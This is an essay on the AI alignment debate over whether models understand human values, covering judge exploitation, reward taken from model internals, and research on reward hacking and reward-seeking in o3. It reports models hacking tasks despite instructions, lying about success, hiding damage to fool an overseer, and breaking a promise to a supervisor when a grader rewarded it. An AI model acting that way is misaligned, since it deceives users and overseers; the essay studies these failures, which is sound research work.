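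### Ordinary cases and cases found by search

A separate objection is that a model's judgements may be sound in everyday cases but not under strong optimisation. Soares wrote that the hard part is finding concepts that remain worth pursuing when a powerful system optimises for them, not working out whom to call when a friend goes into labour and the car has a flat tyre. In the same discussion, Vojta Kovarik was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but doubted that this would remain true if optimisation increased greatly.

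Suppose a judge scores plans from 0 to 10 and is right about 9,999 in every 10,000. The remaining plan would be disastrous, but the judge gives it a 10, while the best good plans get a 9. A test on 20 ordinary plans has a 0.2% chance of including a disastrous one. A search through a million plans will find about 100 of them, and if it picks the highest-scoring plan, it will choose one of these, even if it wasn't designed to exploit the judge's errors.

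Barnett replies that critics who demand more than human-level judgement are asking for more than the problem originally required. Yudkowsky's essay about wishes describes the problem as capturing the judgements that "you would make", which an ordinary person's brain already contains. Barnett also rejects the idea that a safe AI would need the values people would reach after ideal reflection. He sees Yudkowsky's proposal to give an AI such values as something to hope for rather than a minimum requirement for survival.

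This answer is a fair reading of the essay, but Barnett's post defines value identification in one place as specifying a function that matches the judgements of ordinary people, and in another as specifying a function that can be "optimized safely". These definitions are equivalent only if ordinary human judgement is itself safe to optimise. Experiments in which policies learned to exploit model judges suggest that it isn't, and reward models trained on human ratings fail in the same way. Premises 1 and 2 therefore support the conclusion under the first definition but do not settle it under the second.

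Under either definition, Barnett's function captures only shared intent, so a designer would still have to tell the model about a principal's private wishes.

### Taking the reward from a model's own knowledge

Barnett expected designers to be able to ask a later model, one that could also process images, about almost any outcome. A more ambitious proposal skips the questions and takes the reward from inside the model. In outline, designers would:

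1. train a model to predict the world, including what people do;
2. find the part of it that represents what people value;
3. train a policy using the output of that part as its reward.

Basing a reward on a language model's predictions about people is attractive because the reward should stay accurate in new situations as long as the predictions do. A model that predicts how people will behave in an unfamiliar setting has to represent what they want there. There is no comparable reason to expect a reward model fitted to a fixed set of ratings to stay accurate.

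As Stephen McAleese pointed out in a comment on Barnett's post, developers already do part of this, since they usually build reward models from pretrained language models.

The difficulty lies in step 2. Soares wrote in 2016 that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." Barnett thinks GPT-4 already does this rather well, but a model that predicts people must represent many things that resemble their values, including what they say they value and what they would approve of given the evidence they have. For the floor-clearing robot, "the vase is intact" and "the owner thinks the vase is intact" agree whenever she can see the whole floor. If the designers use only examples of this kind to find the concept, they can't tell which of the two they have found. When the vase is broken and the pieces are under the sofa, the owner may still think it is intact, so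 a reward based on her opinion would favour hiding them.

This is a practical worry, as Canavan and colleagues found when they asked for factual accuracy and mostly got political leaning.

A better model doesn't necessarily help. One reply to Barnett made this argument about the goals that a policy picks up in training, and it applies to the search for a reward as well. Suppose the search favours concepts that are simple to specify within the model, so that a concept needing $K$ bits has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$. The odds of finding what people value ($v$) instead of what they would approve of ($a$) are then

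$$\frac{P(v)}{P(a)} = 2^{-(K_v - K_a)}.$$

Suppose it takes 30 bits to specify human values and 25 to specify approval. The odds of selecting human values over approval are then 1 to 32. In a much better model, the two concepts might take 12 and 7 bits. Both would be far easier to specify, but the odds would still be 1 to 32 because they depend only on the difference between the two lengths. These lengths are invented, and nobody knows whether approval is the simpler concept. But the evidence in premise 1, about how easily a model can represent human values, doesn't settle which concept a search or a training run will select.

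Step 3 can fail even when step 2 succeeds. In one experiment, an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level during training, and it learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there. The reward was correct, but the policy had learned something else that earned the same reward. Designers could correct many such mistakes by continuing to train the policy after deployment, but this would come too late for a mistake that can't be undone.

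### The judge's knowledge, the policy's knowledge and the policy's aims

Claims that an AI "understands what we want" can refer to three different things, which designers would have to investigate in different ways.

| | For the floor-clearing robot | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's knowledge | Does the judge recognise hidden breakage as unwanted? | Show the judge the whole episode and ask |
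| The policy's knowledge | Does the policy represent hidden breakage as unwanted? | Ask the policy, or examine its internal activity |
| The policy's aims | If hiding the pieces earned more than avoiding the breakage, which would the policy do? | Separate the two and watch |

A policy's *aim*, in this sense, is whatever its behaviour follows when things that normally occur together no longer do. Barnett's premises 1 and 2 concern the knowledge of a model used as a judge. Premise 3 describes how models behave when they carry out instructions themselves, and that behaviour is only indirect evidence about their aims.

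Barnett's critics argued that aims are harder to correct than knowledge. A model with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions about it, but one with the wrong aims can still predict chemistry well. Other commenters replied that training corrects whatever designers choose to score. If half of the training examples test for good conduct, bad conduct will lower the model's score as much as a false belief does. The critics responded that training scores only behaviour. A model might behave well because doing so serves some unrelated aim, and it would score the same as a model with the aim its designers intended.

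### Models that hack a task and can say so

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that a model hacked its task and, when asked, said the user had not intended this. The answer supports premise 1, since the model judged the user's intent correctly. But the case counts against any version of premise 3 that covers difficult technical tasks, because the model hacked the task even though it could tell that the user didn't intend this.

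*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, in which they call a plan a hack before deciding to use it. In those cases, at least, the models could identify the hack when they acted, whereas an answer given afterwards may only show that a model can recognise a hack in hindsight.

Rogero also reproduces METR's figures on how often reward hacking occurred under different instructions. Rogero writes for MIRI, which is on one side of the debate with Barnett.

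| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The model hacked most often when it was instructed to do what the designer intended. The order of the rates is weak evidence, though, because every rate is a multiple of 5% and could come from as few as 20 attempts. In that case, 95% and 80% are only three attempts apart. The more reliable finding is that no wording brought the rate below 70%. If the model had hacked the task because it misunderstood the request, a plain statement of what the designer wanted should have lowered the rate substantially.

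*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* reports a similar result for OpenAI's o3, which often hacked despite instructions not to. Across four scenarios, o3 hacked far more than the other four models tested. A Claude model judged the outcomes, and the three models that hacked least were all Claude models. Model judges tend to favour models that resemble them, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that instructions often failed.

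Barnett's claim was about what models usually do, and it may well be true of everyday requests. Rogero cites work at Anthropic in which a model that learned to reward hack also became more deceptive. Further training on human ratings removed the deception from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. He also reports severe misconduct, such as lying about whether the work had succeeded, in nearly 2% of a set of real coding sessions. Both premise 3 and the findings about hacked tasks can therefore be correct. Models follow the user's intent most reliably in ordinary conversation and least reliably on hard, automatically scored tasks, which are the ones reinforcement learning uses most.

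### Testing what a policy's behaviour follows

A policy can hack a task out of habit, without representing its grader, which may be a reward model, an evaluation script or a monitor. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied whether a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

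Ordinary observation can't reveal reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. The researchers could have said in the prompt that the grader and the user disagree, but capable models often treat such statements as a test. In one published example, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice.

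They therefore changed what the model had learned, in four steps:

1. They invented a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might favour one way of writing a loop in Python, and OpenAI's leadership another.
2. A language model wrote thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what each authority preferred and said nothing about how AI models behave.
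3. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour.

If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the first copy shows feature $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

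A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The second authority was added because of a failure in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents saying that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. A model told only about the grader's taste could likewise infer that users share it, and would then follow the grader for the users' sake.

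To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. For one coding feature, the gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for this model and 33 for the original.

### What the study found in o3

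The main experiments used copies of o3 that OpenAI saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. On three harmless matters of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, the later copies sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to authority in general. The size of the trend varied between evaluations.

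In a further test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. One copy had learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
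|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Learning that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by nearly 70 late in training. The late copy's rate was already close to 87% before it had seen any documents, so most of the late difference comes from the fall to 9%. In the 9% condition, the model mostly kept its promise even though the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Its honesty depended on the grader as much as its dishonesty did. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

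The result bears most directly on premise 3. These copies of o3 often did what the grader rewarded instead of what the people they were supposed to serve wanted, sometimes while acknowledging the conflict in their reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' summary, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, a stray block of text describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model returns 4. A failure to understand "odd" seems unlikely to explain that answer.

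None of the tested copies was a released product, and safety training might reduce the effect. The researchers doubt that it would reliably remove the underlying tendency, because a model that correctly predicts its graders will also score well in safety training. They can't rule out that some overlooked difference between the sets of documents favoured the grader. The early copy also broke fewer promises after reading either set than before, perhaps because both sets mention honesty so often. That could affect the overall rates, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap between the two conditions was so much wider in the late copy.

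The study also raises a question about premise 2 that it was not designed to answer. A model's verdict on an outcome is also behaviour, and developers train most models partly on how graders score their answers. If a reward-seeking model judged the floor-clearing robot, it might say the owner would mind the broken vase because of what it had learned about owners, or because it expected a grader to reward that answer. In an ordinary case, both would lead to the same verdict. A designer could try to tell them apart by fine-tuning two copies of the judge on documents that describe graders with opposite preferences, then checking whether their verdicts on the vase still agree.
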